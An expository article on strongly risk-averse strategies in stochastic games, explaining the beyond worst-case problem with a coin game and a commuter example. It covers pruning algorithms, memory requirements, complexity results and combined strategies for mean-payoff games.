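# Strongly risk-averse strategies in stochastic games: a guaranteed minimum on every outcome, then the highest expected value

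## The rule and the games it applies to

In decision theory and game theory, a strongly risk-averse decision-maker sets a minimum payoff, rejects every strategy that could end below it, however unlikely, and chooses the remaining strategy with the highest expected payoff. Computer scientists developed the rule for designing controllers that should perform well in normal conditions but must never breach a hard limit.

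A coin game shows how the rule works. A player may toss a fair coin as often as they like. Each toss costs 1, the first head pays 10 and ends the game, and the player may stop at any point. Tossing until a head comes up takes two tosses on average, so it has an expected gain of 8, the highest possible. But the loss has no limit, and one game in 1,024 starts with ten tails, which leaves the player 10 down. Never tossing is the most cautious option. It cannot lose anything, but it gives up the whole expected gain. Suppose the player can bear a loss of at most 3. That rules out every plan that could lead to a fourth toss. The best remaining plan is to toss up to three times and then stop. It gains 9, 8 or 7 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and loses 3 with probability 1/8, so its expected gain is 7, compared with 8 when losses are unlimited.

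The maximin rule of the statistician Abraham Wald selects the option with the best worst outcome, which in this game means never tossing. A strongly risk-averse player instead considers every strategy whose worst outcome meets a fixed minimum and chooses the one with the highest expected value.

### States, strategies and memory

The theory treats such situations as games on a graph. Each node is a state, the situation at one moment, and edges lead from it to the states that can come next. In a turn-based game, every state belongs to whoever moves there: the decision-maker, an opponent or chance. Each edge has a number called its weight, such as −1 for paying for a toss. A play, or outcome, is one complete path through the graph. Plays are infinite by convention, so a game that ends has a final state whose only edge leads back to itself with weight 0. A value function assigns each play a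 single payoff. Total payoff is the sum of the weights, and mean payoff is their long-run average per step.

A strategy specifies the next move, or probabilities for the possible moves, after every history that ends with the decision-maker to move. Its memory is what it has to remember of that history, measured by the number of internal states a machine would need to carry out the strategy. In the coin game, "toss at most three times" needs four states, because the player faces the same choice after every tail and has to know whether there have been zero, one, two or three tosses. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state of the game, so a memoryless player who doesn't randomise either tosses until a head comes up or never tosses.

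The first of those two strategies has the best average and the second has the best worst case, but the rule selects neither. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) studied two payoffs, the mean payoff and the cost of reaching a target. For both payoffs, memoryless strategies are enough to optimise the worst case alone or the expectation alone, but a strategy that must account for both may need memory.

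### An opponent, chance, or both

In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger compare the main models, which they name by the number of players, counting chance as half a player.

In a two-player game, an opponent owns every state that the decision-maker does not. If an opponent chose which face the coin showed, they would show tails forever, and the most the player could guarantee would be 0, by staying out. The game has no probabilities, so the natural measure of a strategy is its worst-case value.

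In a Markov decision process (MDP), or 1½-player game, chance replaces the opponent, and its probabilities are known. The original coin game is an MDP. Once the player chooses a strategy, the outcome depends only on chance, so the strategy has a definite expected value.

A stochastic game, or 2½-player game, has two players and chance. Suppose a dealer chooses before each toss between the fair coin and a bad one that lands heads one time in four. The usual measure is then the expected gain that the player can guarantee against every dealer strategy. For a player who stops after three tosses, it is about 3.47 instead of 7, because the dealer's best strategy is to always choose the bad coin. An MDP is the special case in which one of the two players has no states to move from.

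If the opponent in a two-player game chooses moves with fixed probabilities, the game becomes an MDP for the decision-maker. The same graph can therefore model both an opponent who may do anything and one who behaves as usual.

### The beyond worst-case problem

Bruyère and colleagues built their formal problem on that double use. The input is a two-player game with a starting state, a value function f, a stochastic model of how the opponent normally behaves, and two thresholds, μ for the worst case and ν for the expected value. The beyond worst-case problem is to decide whether the decision-maker has a finite-memory strategy such that

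- f(π) > μ for every opponent strategy and every outcome π that can then occur;
- E[f] > ν when the opponent follows the stochastic model.

A single strategy has to meet both conditions. When the numbers are costs, the inequalities are reversed. The strategy must use finite memory because an engineer cannot build a controller with infinite memory. In the coin game, the opponent chooses the face, the stochastic model is the fair coin, and a largest tolerable loss of 3 corresponds to μ = −4. The answer is then yes for every ν below 7 and no for every ν of 7 or more, so 7 is the "highest expected value" in the rule.

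The problem is new only when μ < ν. If μ ≥ ν and every outcome of a strategy exceeds μ, its expected value also exceeds μ, and therefore ν, whatever the probabilities are. The second condition then holds automatically, leaving the ordinary worst-case problem.

The threshold also cannot be set too high. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012) show in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees* that, in MDPs with a finite number of steps, a policy can keep every total reward above a level L exactly when L is below the maximin value. In the coin game that value is 0. A threshold of −0.5 can be met, but only by not playing. Lowering the threshold to −4 allows strategies with a higher expected value.

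The inequalities are strict because, in some games, strategies can get arbitrarily close to a value but none reaches it. With "at least" instead of "more than", every theorem would need a small error term ε. The coin example can also produce such a case once certainty is defined more precisely.

### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure

If we ignore the costs, the only question is whether a head will come up. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) distinguishes three senses in which the answer to such a question can be yes.

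*Surely* means on every outcome, and *almost surely* means with probability 1. A player who tosses a fair coin until a head appears will almost surely get one, because the chance that the first k tosses are all tails is 1/2ᵏ, which shrinks to zero. The player does not surely get one, because tails forever is a possible sequence. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, give an engineering example in which a sender keeps resending a message over a network that loses each copy with a fixed probability. If a player can surely reach a target, the number of rounds needed has a fixed upper bound. If the player can reach it only almost surely, the expected number of rounds is bounded (two for the coin), but the actual number is not.

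Limit-surely means that for every ε > 0 some strategy, possibly a different one for each ε, succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Tossing a coin until a head comes meets this trivially. The two notions differ when the tossing must also end surely, that is, on every sequence of outcomes. Yamauchi and Tei (2026) analyse this case in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*. A player who gives up after N failed tosses gets a head with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which is 0.999 for ten tosses and more than 0.999999 for twenty. But the player must stop at some point even if every toss is tails, so no permitted strategy reaches probability 1, and getting a head is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

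It is the added sure requirement that makes the difference. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, work with parity conditions, a standard way of writing requirements on infinite plays. For a single such condition, almost-sure and limit-sure coincide in MDPs and in turn-based stochastic games. Once a second condition must hold surely, they come apart even in MDPs. (When players move simultaneously the gap can open without any sure condition. In an example that de Alfaro and colleagues use, a player hides from an opponent who has one snowball. By running for home with a small probability p each round, the player gets there dry with probability 1 − p, and no strategy makes it 1.)

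The rule may not select a strategy, because there may be no best safe strategy. Suppose a head pays 1 and tossing is free, but the player must eventually stop. The safe strategies then have expected values of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and allowing one more toss always gives a higher value. The beyond worst-case problem still has an answer because it uses a strict inequality, and the answer is yes for every ν below 1, since some safe strategy has an expected value above ν.

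For many practical limits the distinctions disappear. A safety requirement has the form "never enter a bad state". Any breach happens after finitely many moves, so if each of those moves has a positive probability, the breach does too. Avoiding a breach with probability 1 is then the same as avoiding it altogether. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) shows that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety coincide even for a team whose members have no common source of random signals. Ermon and colleagues observe that sure and almost-sure limits on the total reward over a fixed number of steps also coincide, because only finitely many totals can occur. For example, "never more than 3 down over twenty tosses" means the same thing under either reading, but "a head eventually comes" does not, because no finite run of tails violates it.

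### Possible events and probable ones

The sure part of the rule depends only on which events are possible, not on their probabilities. In *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Gaba (2026) discards the probabilities and treats chance as an adversary when finding the states from which a requirement can hold surely. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus) makes the same point about worst-case cost, for which the probability of a course of events is "significant only to the extent that it is zero or non-zero".

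If the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, a player who can lose at most 3 still may not plan a fourth toss. If it lands heads only once in 20, three tosses are still safe, but each toss now loses half a unit on average, so the player does best to stay out. Better estimates of the probabilities can improve the choice among safe strategies, but they cannot make an unsafe strategy safe as long as the set of possible events stays the same.

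The rule depends on which outcomes count as "possible", and the literature uses that word in different ways. Suppose a coin that lands on its rim would cost the player 50, and the stochastic model gives this probability zero. For Coraluppi and Marcus, the worst case covers only outcomes with non-zero probability in the model, so it excludes the rim. Bruyère and colleagues deliberately allow edges with probability zero, arguing that a model of normal behaviour cannot be expected to include every move open to a hostile environment. If the graph contains the rim, even a single toss is unsafe. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether to include it, and cannot do so from data about how the coin usually falls.

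### Where the term comes from

The phrase "strongly risk averse" comes from the 2013 paper, where it describes strategies that "avoid at all cost outcomes that are below a given threshold" and, subject to that, maximise the expectation. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to consider such strategies, and they repeat this in a short exposition, *Expectations or Guarantees?* (2014). They contrast the rule with percentile criteria and others that make a bad outcome unlikely but still possible.

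This claim goes too far if it is about the rule alone. Coraluppi and Marcus had already stated the rule for MDPs in 1998, bounding the worst-case cost and then minimising the expected cost among the policies that respect the bound. A year before the 2013 paper, Ermon and colleagues maximised expected utility over policies whose total reward stays above a fixed level in every realisation, and tested the method on real road networks. Hodges and Lehmann proposed a similar rule in statistics much earlier, in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952). They would admit only procedures whose maximum risk exceeds Wald's minimax value by no more than a given amount, and choose among them by average risk under a prior guessed from experience. Risk in that setting is an expected loss, so their cap does not limit the loss in every outcome.

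The 2013 paper added an opponent who is free to depart from the stochastic model. It also extended the rule to infinite plays whose payoff is a long-run average. There, the safe strategies have no obvious finite description, so one cannot simply list them and pick the best.

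## A commuter who must arrive within an hour

Bruyère and colleagues introduce the beyond worst-case problem with a journey to work. A commuter must not be late for an important meeting in an hour and, subject to that, wants the shortest average journey. The numbers are now travel times in minutes, so the threshold is an upper limit and a lower expected value is better.

One of the four, Randour (2014), in *Synthesis in Multi-Criteria Quantitative Games*, gives the times and probabilities. From home the commuter can choose between three means of transport:

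- The bicycle always takes 45 minutes.
- The car takes 1 minute to reach the traffic, and then 20, 30 or 70 minutes with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.
- The station is 2 minutes away. With probability 0.9 the train leaves and takes 35 minutes. With probability 0.1 there is a delay, which costs 1 minute and leaves the commuter in the waiting room. From there they can wait 3 minutes and try again with the same odds, or go home in 2 minutes and choose again.

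The car averages 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 33 minutes, the lowest average of any strategy, but one journey in ten takes 71 minutes. The bicycle always arrives within an hour and averages 45 minutes.

Waiting for the train however long it takes averages 37.44 minutes. The journey takes 37 minutes without delays, and each delay adds 4 minutes, with an average of 1/9 delays per journey. This plan is unsafe too. Endless delays, like endless tails in the coin game, have probability zero but remain possible, as Randour (2016) points out in *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*. A long enough finite series of delays also breaks any given deadline, and this has a positive probability of happening.

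The best safe plan is to try the train and, after a third delay in a row, go home and cycle. It has four outcomes:

| Delays | Journey time (minutes) | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 35 = 37 | 0.9 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 37 + 4 = 41 | 0.09 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 41 + 4 = 45 | 0.009 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 11 + 2 + 45 = 58 | 0.001 | 0.058 |

In the last row, 11 is the number of minutes that have passed when the third delay sends the commuter back to the waiting room. The average is 37.453 minutes, which agrees with the 37.45 that Bruyère and colleagues report. With the guarantee, the commute therefore takes about four and a half minutes longer on average than by car, and only slightly longer than if the commuter waits indefinitely for the train.

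The same arithmetic gives the best plan for other deadlines:

| Latest permitted arrival (minutes) | Best safe plan | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Cycle at once | 45 |
| 50 | Cycle after one delay | 38.3 |
| 54 | Cycle after two delays | 37.53 |
| 58 | Cycle after three delays | 37.453 |
| 62 | Cycle after four delays | 37.445 |
| 71 | Drive | 33 |

The average falls in very uneven steps as the deadline gets later. Moving the deadline from 45 minutes to 50 saves 6.7 minutes on average, because it allows one attempt at the train. Moving it from 50 to 70 saves less than one more minute. At 71 minutes, the car becomes safe and the average drops by over four minutes.

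If each attempt fails with probability q instead of 0.1, the three-delay plan averages 37 + 4q + 4q² + 13q³ minutes, and its longest journey is still 58 minutes. The bicycle is the better choice when q exceeds about 0.65.

### Why the printed figures differ

Published accounts of the example give slightly different figures, mostly because the authors changed the times. In slides from October 2013, Bruyère and colleagues have the commuter wait 4 minutes instead of 3 and get home in 1 minute instead of 2. The three-delay plan then takes at most 59 minutes and averages 37.562, though the slides give the average as 37.58 and the short exposition that Bruyère and colleagues published in 2014 gives it as 37.56. The plan is still safe but no longer the best, because going home and back to the station takes 3 minutes, one less than waiting. A commuter who does this after each of the first two delays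 averages 37.452 minutes and takes at most 57.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014), a later survey, gives a maximum of 58 and an average of 37.34 for the three-delay plan. The slides for *Planning a Journey in an Uncertain Environment* (Randour, 2016) include the times for the same example, but no longer add a separate minute for a delay. With those times, going home after the third delay gives a maximum of 55 and an average of 37.342, while going home after the fourth gives 58 and 37.334. The survey thus seems to combine the maximum of the four-delay plan with the average of the three-delay plan. The differences are a fraction of a minute and do not affect the argument. The rest of this section uses the times in Randour's thesis.

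### Adding the elapsed time to each state

A commuter with three options can list the plans by hand, but a larger game needs a general method. Bruyère and colleagues use one that applies to any shortest path problem, meaning a game in which the decision-maker wants to reach a target and every edge has a positive whole-number weight. The method first removes every move that could lead to a breach of the limit, then minimises the expected total weight using the remaining moves.

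Whether a move is safe depends on both the commuter's location and the time elapsed. In the waiting room, for example, the commuter can safely wait after 3 minutes but not after 11. The first step is therefore to build a larger game in which each state records both the location and the time elapsed.

The total cost must stay strictly below the limit μ. The new game has a state (s, u) for every original state s and every whole number u from 0 to μ − 1, which means that the play has reached s at a cost of u. An edge of weight w from s to t becomes an edge from (s, u) to (t, u + w). If u + w is μ or more, the edge leads instead to (t, ⊤), where ⊤ stands for every cost that is too high. Costs never go down, so a play that reaches a ⊤ state can no longer stay below the limit, and there is no need to track its exact cost.

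The commuter's map has five places: home, station, waiting room, traffic and work. With μ = 60 there are 61 possible cost entries for each, and so 305 states. (An arrival at exactly 60 minutes counts as late here, but the best plan would be the same if it did not.)

### Working backwards from arrival in time

The second step finds the states from which the commuter can force an arrival in time. It starts with the copies of "work" that have a cost below 60 and repeatedly adds states according to two rules:

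- Add a state where the decision-maker moves if at least one of its edges leads to a state already in the set.
- Add a state where the opponent or chance moves if all of its edges lead to states already in the set.

The set is complete when neither rule adds anything more. Game theorists call it the attractor of the target. The second rule ignores probabilities and also covers edges that have probability zero in the stochastic model.

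Cycling takes 45 minutes, so every copy of "home" with at most 14 minutes gone is in the safe set, since 14 + 45 = 59. Going home from the waiting room takes 2 minutes, so the waiting room is safe with up to 12 minutes gone. The station is safe only if both possible events lead to safe states. A delay takes 1 minute and leads to the waiting room, so the station is safe with up to 11 minutes gone, and a train departing then would easily arrive in time. No copy of "traffic" is in the set, because heavy traffic takes 70 minutes.

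The third step deletes all other states and the edges that lead to them. This removes the car as an option. In the waiting room, the commuter may wait only if at most 8 minutes have passed, because waiting takes 3 minutes and the station is safe only up to minute 11.

Randour and colleagues describe the same pruning from the other direction. They start with all the actions in states still within the limit and none in states that have exceeded it. They then remove any action that could lead to a state with no actions left, and repeat until nothing changes.

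### Minimising the average over what remains

The fourth step brings back the probabilities by turning the opponent's states into chance states that follow the stochastic model, so the reduced game becomes an MDP. If the model has memory, for instance if a second delay is more likely after a first, the construction also adds that memory to each state.

The remaining problem is the ordinary one of minimising an expected cost, which linear programming solves. Randour and colleagues assign an unknown xₛ to every state s outside the target. For each action available at s, xₛ can be at most the cost of the action plus the expected value of the unknown at the next state, counting the target as 0. Maximising the sum of the unknowns gives the lowest expected cost from each state, and any action for which xₛ equals this limit is a best move.

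The commuter's game is small enough to solve by hand. Time only increases, so the reduced graph has no loops and one can work back from the latest states. The table gives the average arrival time, counted from the start of the journey, for each move at the points the best plan can reach, assuming the best safe play afterwards.

| Place and minutes gone | Average arrival for each move |
|---|---|
| Home, 13 | Cycle: 58. Train and car: deleted |
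| Waiting room, 11 | Go home: 58. Wait: deleted |
| Waiting room, 7 | Wait: 46.3. Go home: 47.3 |
| Waiting room, 3 | Wait: 41.53. Go home: 42.53 |
| Home, 0 | Train: 37.453. Cycle: 45. Car: deleted |

The figure of 46.3, for example, is the expected arrival time if the commuter waits until minute 10. The commuter then leaves and arrives at minute 45 with probability 0.9, or meets a third delay and arrives at minute 58 with probability 0.1. Going home at minute 3 or 7 is one minute worse than waiting, because the commuter would then do best to return to the station, and the round trip takes 4 minutes while waiting takes 3. The best moves in the table form the plan to cycle after three delays.

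### Why the pruning is exact

The method gives the right answer only if the reduced game allows all the safe strategies and no others.

Every strategy in the reduced game is safe. Each decision-maker state in it has at least one edge left, and each opponent state has all its original edges, since otherwise the state would not have entered the attractor. A play therefore cannot leave the reduced game or get stuck before the target. It also cannot go on forever, because each step costs at least 1 and the cost so far must stay below the limit μ. It must therefore end at a copy of the target with a total cost below μ.

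No safe strategy is lost either. Suppose that a strategy has some outcome that passes through a deleted state. From that state the decision-maker could not force an arrival in time, whatever they did next, so the opponent has replies that lead to a breach. The strategy was unsafe from the start. A safe strategy never enters a deleted state, and the pruning leaves all its moves in place. (A randomised strategy that enters a deleted state with any positive probability is unsafe for the same reason.)

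The two games also have matching histories, because the sequence of places visited determines the cost so far. Each safe strategy in the original game therefore corresponds to exactly one strategy in the reduced game, with the same outcomes and expected cost, so a strategy with the lowest expected cost in the reduced game also has the lowest expected cost of any safe strategy in the original.

The commuter must rule out any option that could take more than an hour before minimising the average journey time. If they minimised the average first, they would choose the car, and checking it afterwards would show only that it could make them late, not which option to take instead.

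### Why the strategy needs memory

In the enlarged game the best strategy is memoryless, since each state already includes the elapsed time. In the original game the commuter has to remember the elapsed time or, equivalently, count the delays. Without memory they would have to act the same way on every visit to the waiting room, either always waiting or always going home and setting out for the station again, and either could continue forever. Choosing at random does not help, because an endless run would still be possible. The only safe memoryless strategy is to cycle at once, which takes about seven and a half minutes longer on average than the best strategy with memory.

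Bruyère and colleagues use a family of games with only three states to show how much memory such a strategy may need. At the first state, the player chooses between a gamble and a sure route to the target. The gamble costs 1 to enter. A fair coin then sends the play to the target or back to the first state, and either move costs 1 more. Each attempt therefore costs 2 and succeeds half the time. The sure route costs half the limit μ, rounded down.

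For μ = 13 the sure route costs 6. A player who takes it at once pays 6. A player who makes one attempt first pays 2 with probability 1/2 and 8 with probability 1/2, which averages 5. In general, n attempts before the sure route give an average of 4 + 2/2ⁿ and a highest possible cost of 2n + 6:

| Attempts before the sure route | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
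| 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.125 | 14 |
| No limit | 4 | No limit |

Every further attempt lowers the average, but the total has to stay below 13, so a fourth attempt is unsafe. The best safe strategy makes three attempts and needs four memory states, like the plan of at most three tosses in the coin game. If the average has to be below 4.5, fewer states are not enough, because two attempts average exactly 4.5.

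The games in the family have limits μ of 13, 17, 21 and so on, and the best strategy makes μ/4 attempts, rounded down. For a limit of 1,000,001, it has to count 250,000 attempts, although the game still has three states and the limit takes only seven digits to write.

This result concerns meeting an exact threshold, and a player who accepts nearly the best average would need far less memory. At that limit, thirty attempts followed by the sure route already bring the average to within 0.0005 of 4, the value for unlimited attempts. The commuter's third attempt also makes little difference, shortening the average journey by less than five seconds.

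The choice also depends on the length of the sure route. Randour works through the same graph with a sure route of 5 and a limit of 8. A single attempt is safe there and lowers the average from 5 to 4.5. A second attempt is not safe, because two failed attempts take 4 and the sure route would bring the total to 9, over the limit.

### How hard the problem is

Finding only the lowest expected cost, or only the lowest guaranteed cost, takes polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Randour and colleagues explain that a player needs no memory to achieve the lowest guaranteed cost, because every loop adds to the cost and a player who cares only about the worst case gains nothing by returning to a state. A player who can force an arrival at all can do so in at most as many steps as there are states.

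That shortcut fails for the combined problem. Under the best plan, the commuter deliberately returns to the station because another attempt improves the average, and the elapsed time determines how many times the commuter can return.

Bruyère and colleagues prove that their method takes pseudo-polynomial time. The time grows polynomially with the size of the graph, the size of the stochastic model, the number of digits in the expected-value threshold and the value of μ. It depends on the value of μ, rather than its number of digits, because the enlarged game has μ + 1 copies of every state. If the commuter's times were known to the millisecond, the limit would be 3,600,000, which has only five more digits than before, but the five places would become about 18 million states. Memory has the same kind of bound, and the three-state family shows that this is unavoidable.

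A fundamentally faster method is unlikely, because the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Bruyère and colleagues prove NP-hardness by turning a counting problem, the Kth largest subset problem, into a shortest path game. The counting problem is to decide whether at least K subsets of a given list of positive whole numbers each have a sum of at most L.

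The game has two parts. In the first, a fair coin toss for each number in the list decides whether it is selected. All subsets are equally likely, and the weights are chosen so that the player can tell from the total weight so far whether the sum of the selected numbers is above L. In the second part, the player chooses between two exits. The first adds very little weight under the stochastic model, but an opponent can make it add a lot by using an edge that has probability zero in the model. The second always adds a lot of weight but is always safe. The weights make the first exit safe exactly when the sum is at most L.

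Take the list 1, 2, 3 with L = 3. Five of the eight subsets qualify: the empty set, the three single numbers, and the pair of 1 and 2. The construction then works as follows:

- Selecting a number costs four times its value, and skipping it costs 1. Subsets with a sum of at most 3 therefore cost at most 15, and all others cost at least 16.
- The limit is 1,248. The first exit costs 2 under the model, but an opponent can raise this to 1,232. The total is then at most 1,247 after a qualifying subset and at least 1,248 after any other.
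- The second exit always costs 1,223, which keeps the total below the limit after every subset.

The best safe strategy uses the first exit after the five qualifying subsets and the second exit after the other three, for an average cost of 473.375. The expected-value threshold for at least five qualifying subsets is 478.625. The average is below this, so the answer is yes. The threshold for at least six is 324.75. The average is above this, so the answer is no. Because the best safe average depends on how many subsets qualify, solving the game also answers the counting question.

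That probably puts the problem outside NP. Haase and Kiefer later proved that the Kth largest subset problem is complete for PP, the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether a majority of the possible runs of a coin-tossing computation end in "yes". Listing K subsets that qualify would prove that they exist, but K can be exponentially large. By the reduction, the shortest path game is also PP-hard. If it were in NP, Toda's theorem would imply that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, collapses to a low level, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

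The hardness comes from large numbers, since the limit in the reduction grows exponentially with the length of the list. When the limit is small compared with the size of the graph, as it is for a timetable in minutes, pruning first and then optimising takes polynomial time.

Infinite memory would not lower the expected cost further. The reduced game represents all safe strategies, including those that use the entire past, and a finite MDP of this kind always has a memoryless strategy with the lowest expected cost. In the original game, that strategy needs only the cost so far and, where the stochastic model has memory, the model's current state. A best safe strategy therefore exists whenever any safe strategy does, unlike in the game with free tosses, where one more toss always helped. This argument depends on a finite list of safe moves, which is not available when the payoff is a long-run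 average.

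## A system that runs forever and is judged by its long-run average

Unlike a commute, a web server or a power controller has no last step. Its natural payoff is the mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step. If the running average never settles, the mean payoff is the lowest level it keeps returning to.

The commuter's method of deleting unsafe moves does not work for this payoff. The commuter cannot recover lost minutes, so more moves become unsafe as time passes. But a finite loss has no effect on a long-run average, because it is spread over an unlimited number of steps.

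Bruyère and colleagues give an example in which the player chooses again and again between two loops, each two steps long:

- The steady loop pays 1 at each step, so its average is 1.
- The risky loop pays 0 and then either 9 or −1, with equal probability. Its expected average is 2, but an opponent who always chose −1 could hold it to −1/2.

Every outcome must average more than the threshold of 0. A player who takes the risky loop a million times, loses every time and then takes the steady loop forever still averages 1. A single use of the risky loop is therefore always safe, whatever has happened before. But taking it every time is unsafe, because the player could lose every time. Deleting unsafe moves would therefore remove nothing from this game, and unsafe strategies would still be possible.

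Choosing at random doesn't help here, just as it didn't help the commuter, so the only safe memoryless strategy is to take the steady loop forever, which averages 1.

### Repairing losses when they occur

Bruyère and colleagues' solution, the combined strategy, switches between two memoryless strategies. One has the best expected average and the other has the best guaranteed average. The player repeats the following round:

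1. Follow the strategy with the best expected average for K steps and add up the payoffs.
2. If the sum is positive, start a new round.
3. Otherwise, follow the strategy with the best guaranteed average for L steps, and then start a new round.

Take K = L = 2 in the example. The player starts each round with the risky loop. After a 9, the round ends and a new one begins. After a −1, the player takes the steady loop once, which brings the round's total to +1 over four steps. Even if every risky loop loses, the average is 1/4. Under the stochastic model, a round gains 9 or 1 with equal probability, 5 on average, and takes two or four steps, 3 on average. The expected long-run average is therefore 5/3.

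Longer rounds do better. The table uses the shortest repair that always makes the round's total positive.

| Risky loops per round | Repair steps | Chance of repair | Expected average | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.667 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1.8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/8 | 1.923 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 6 | 1/32 | 1.982 | 1/16 |
| 9 | 10 | 1/512 | 1.999 | 1/28 |

From the first row to the last, the repair becomes five times as long but 256 times as rare. (The improvement is not perfectly steady. With ten loops, a single win leaves a sum of exactly 0, which also calls for repair, and the expected average slips to 1.994.)

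The same reasoning works in general. If no weight exceeds W in size, the sum after K steps is at least −K·W. The cautious strategy gains a fixed positive amount per step, apart from a limited number of steps that do not complete a cycle, so a repair length proportional to K is enough. The chance of needing a repair falls exponentially in K, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of many random payoffs is far from its expected value. The expected repair time per round is this chance multiplied by the repair length, so it tends to zero as K grows. Because the weights are whole numbers, a round with a positive total gains at least 1 in at most K + L steps, which guarantees an average of at least 1/(K + L) on every outcome.

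The player has to keep track of the sum. If they made repairs after every round, whether or not they had lost, the time spent on the steady loop would grow in proportion to K, and the expected average in the example would stay below 5/3 however long the rounds were.

In *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015) conclude that in games like this one, a player can meet any worst-case threshold below the best guaranteed average together with any expected-value threshold below the best expected average. The commuter gave up about four and a half minutes for a guarantee, but here the player can make the loss in expected average as small as they like.

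### Where a play can settle

In a larger game, the player also has to choose which states to stay in over the long run. An end component is a set of states in an MDP, each reachable from the others, in which the player can remain forever. Whatever the player does, the states that a play visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. The steps before the play settles in an end component do not affect the average, so the expected mean payoff depends only on which end components the player settles in and how they play there.

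Bruyère and colleagues' algorithm has five steps:

1. Shift the threshold to 0. If it is a fraction a/b, replace each weight w with b·w − a, and the expected-value threshold ν with b·ν − a. For a threshold of −3/2, for example, each weight w becomes 2w + 3.
2. Remove every state from which an opponent can force an average of 0 or less. A player who enters such a state cannot rely on earlier gains, because they no longer count. If the stochastic model has memory, add it to the states, as in the commuter's game.
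3. Find the winning end components. An end component is winning if, from each of its states, the player can guarantee an average above 0 without leaving, against every sequence of moves that have positive probability in the model. Otherwise it is losing.
4. Set all weights outside the winning components to 0.
5. Compute the highest expected average in the resulting MDP. The answer to the beyond worst-case problem is yes exactly when this exceeds ν.

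The two loops above belong to a larger game with three main end components, whose best expected averages are 4, 3 and 2. The component worth 4 is losing because an opponent can choose a payoff of −1 there every time, and that choice has probability 1/2 in the model. Step 4 therefore removes its value. The other two components are winning, and the player can reach the one worth 3 with probability 1. The highest expected average is therefore 3, and the answer is yes for every ν below 3.

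A finite-memory player cannot benefit from the losing component. If they had a positive chance of staying there forever, they would eventually repeat the same behaviour in the same situations, and an opponent could break the guarantee by making the worst choice each time.

Step 4 uses 0 because every winning component is worth more than 0 after the shift. A player who maximises the average in the modified game therefore has no reason to settle outside the winning components.

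Step 3 must account for losing end components that contain smaller winning ones. The algorithm first finds the largest end components. If one is losing, it removes the states from which the opponent can keep the average at or below 0, then repeats the search on the rest. This avoids listing every end component, since there can be exponentially many. Two overlapping winning components would combine into a larger winning one, so the largest winning components never overlap, and there are at most as many of them as there are states.

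To turn the result into a strategy, the player follows the best strategy for the modified game for a fixed number of steps, N. If they are then in a winning component, they start the combined strategy. Otherwise, they play for the best guarantee from then on. In the three-component game, the player reaches the component worth 3 in six steps with probability only 3/8, but this probability approaches 1 as N grows. With large enough N, K and L, the expected average comes as close to 3 as desired.

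### Moves that should never happen

The component worth 3 also has two loops. The risky one gives a reward of 0 and then 13 or −1 with equal probability. The steady one gives 0 and then 1, but the opponent has another move that gives −1 instead of 1. That move has probability zero in the stochastic model. An opponent free to use it could keep the player's average below zero for as long as the player stayed in the component. The component still counts as winning because step 3 includes only moves with positive probability.

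The player follows the combined strategy as long as the opponent makes only moves that the model allows. As soon as the opponent makes any other move, such as the extra move, the player switches permanently to a strategy that guarantees an average above the threshold. Step 2 ensures that such a strategy exists in every remaining state. In this example, the strategy takes the player to the component with payoffs 9 and −1, where the steady loop guarantees an average of 1. The switch does not reduce the expected value because it has probability zero under the model.

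(Bruyère and colleagues illustrate this component with K = L = 2 and report an expected average of 13/6. But a lost risky loop followed by one steady loop adds up to exactly 0, which does not exceed the threshold. The repair needs two steady loops, and the expected average is then 7/4. Longer rounds still bring it as close to 3 as desired.)

The switch makes the strategy sensitive to small errors in the model. If the modeller has left out a rare but harmless event, the player's average drops permanently from nearly 3 to 1 the first time that event occurs. Bruyère and colleagues mention milder versions, in which the player reacts only to dangerous moves or only after several surprises. They use the permanent switch because it is easier to analyse and is enough to prove their theorem.

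### Complexity and memory

Combining the two requirements made the commuter's polynomial-time problem NP-hard, but it adds almost no difficulty for long-run averages. The algorithm solves the ordinary worst-case problem a polynomial number of times, and everything else takes polynomial time. The worst-case problem is in both NP and coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs), and Bruyère and colleagues show that the beyond worst-case problem is too.

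It is also at least as hard as the worst-case problem, since ν can be set so low that every strategy meets it. No polynomial-time algorithm for the worst-case problem was known when the paper was written, but finding one would make both problems solvable in polynomial time.

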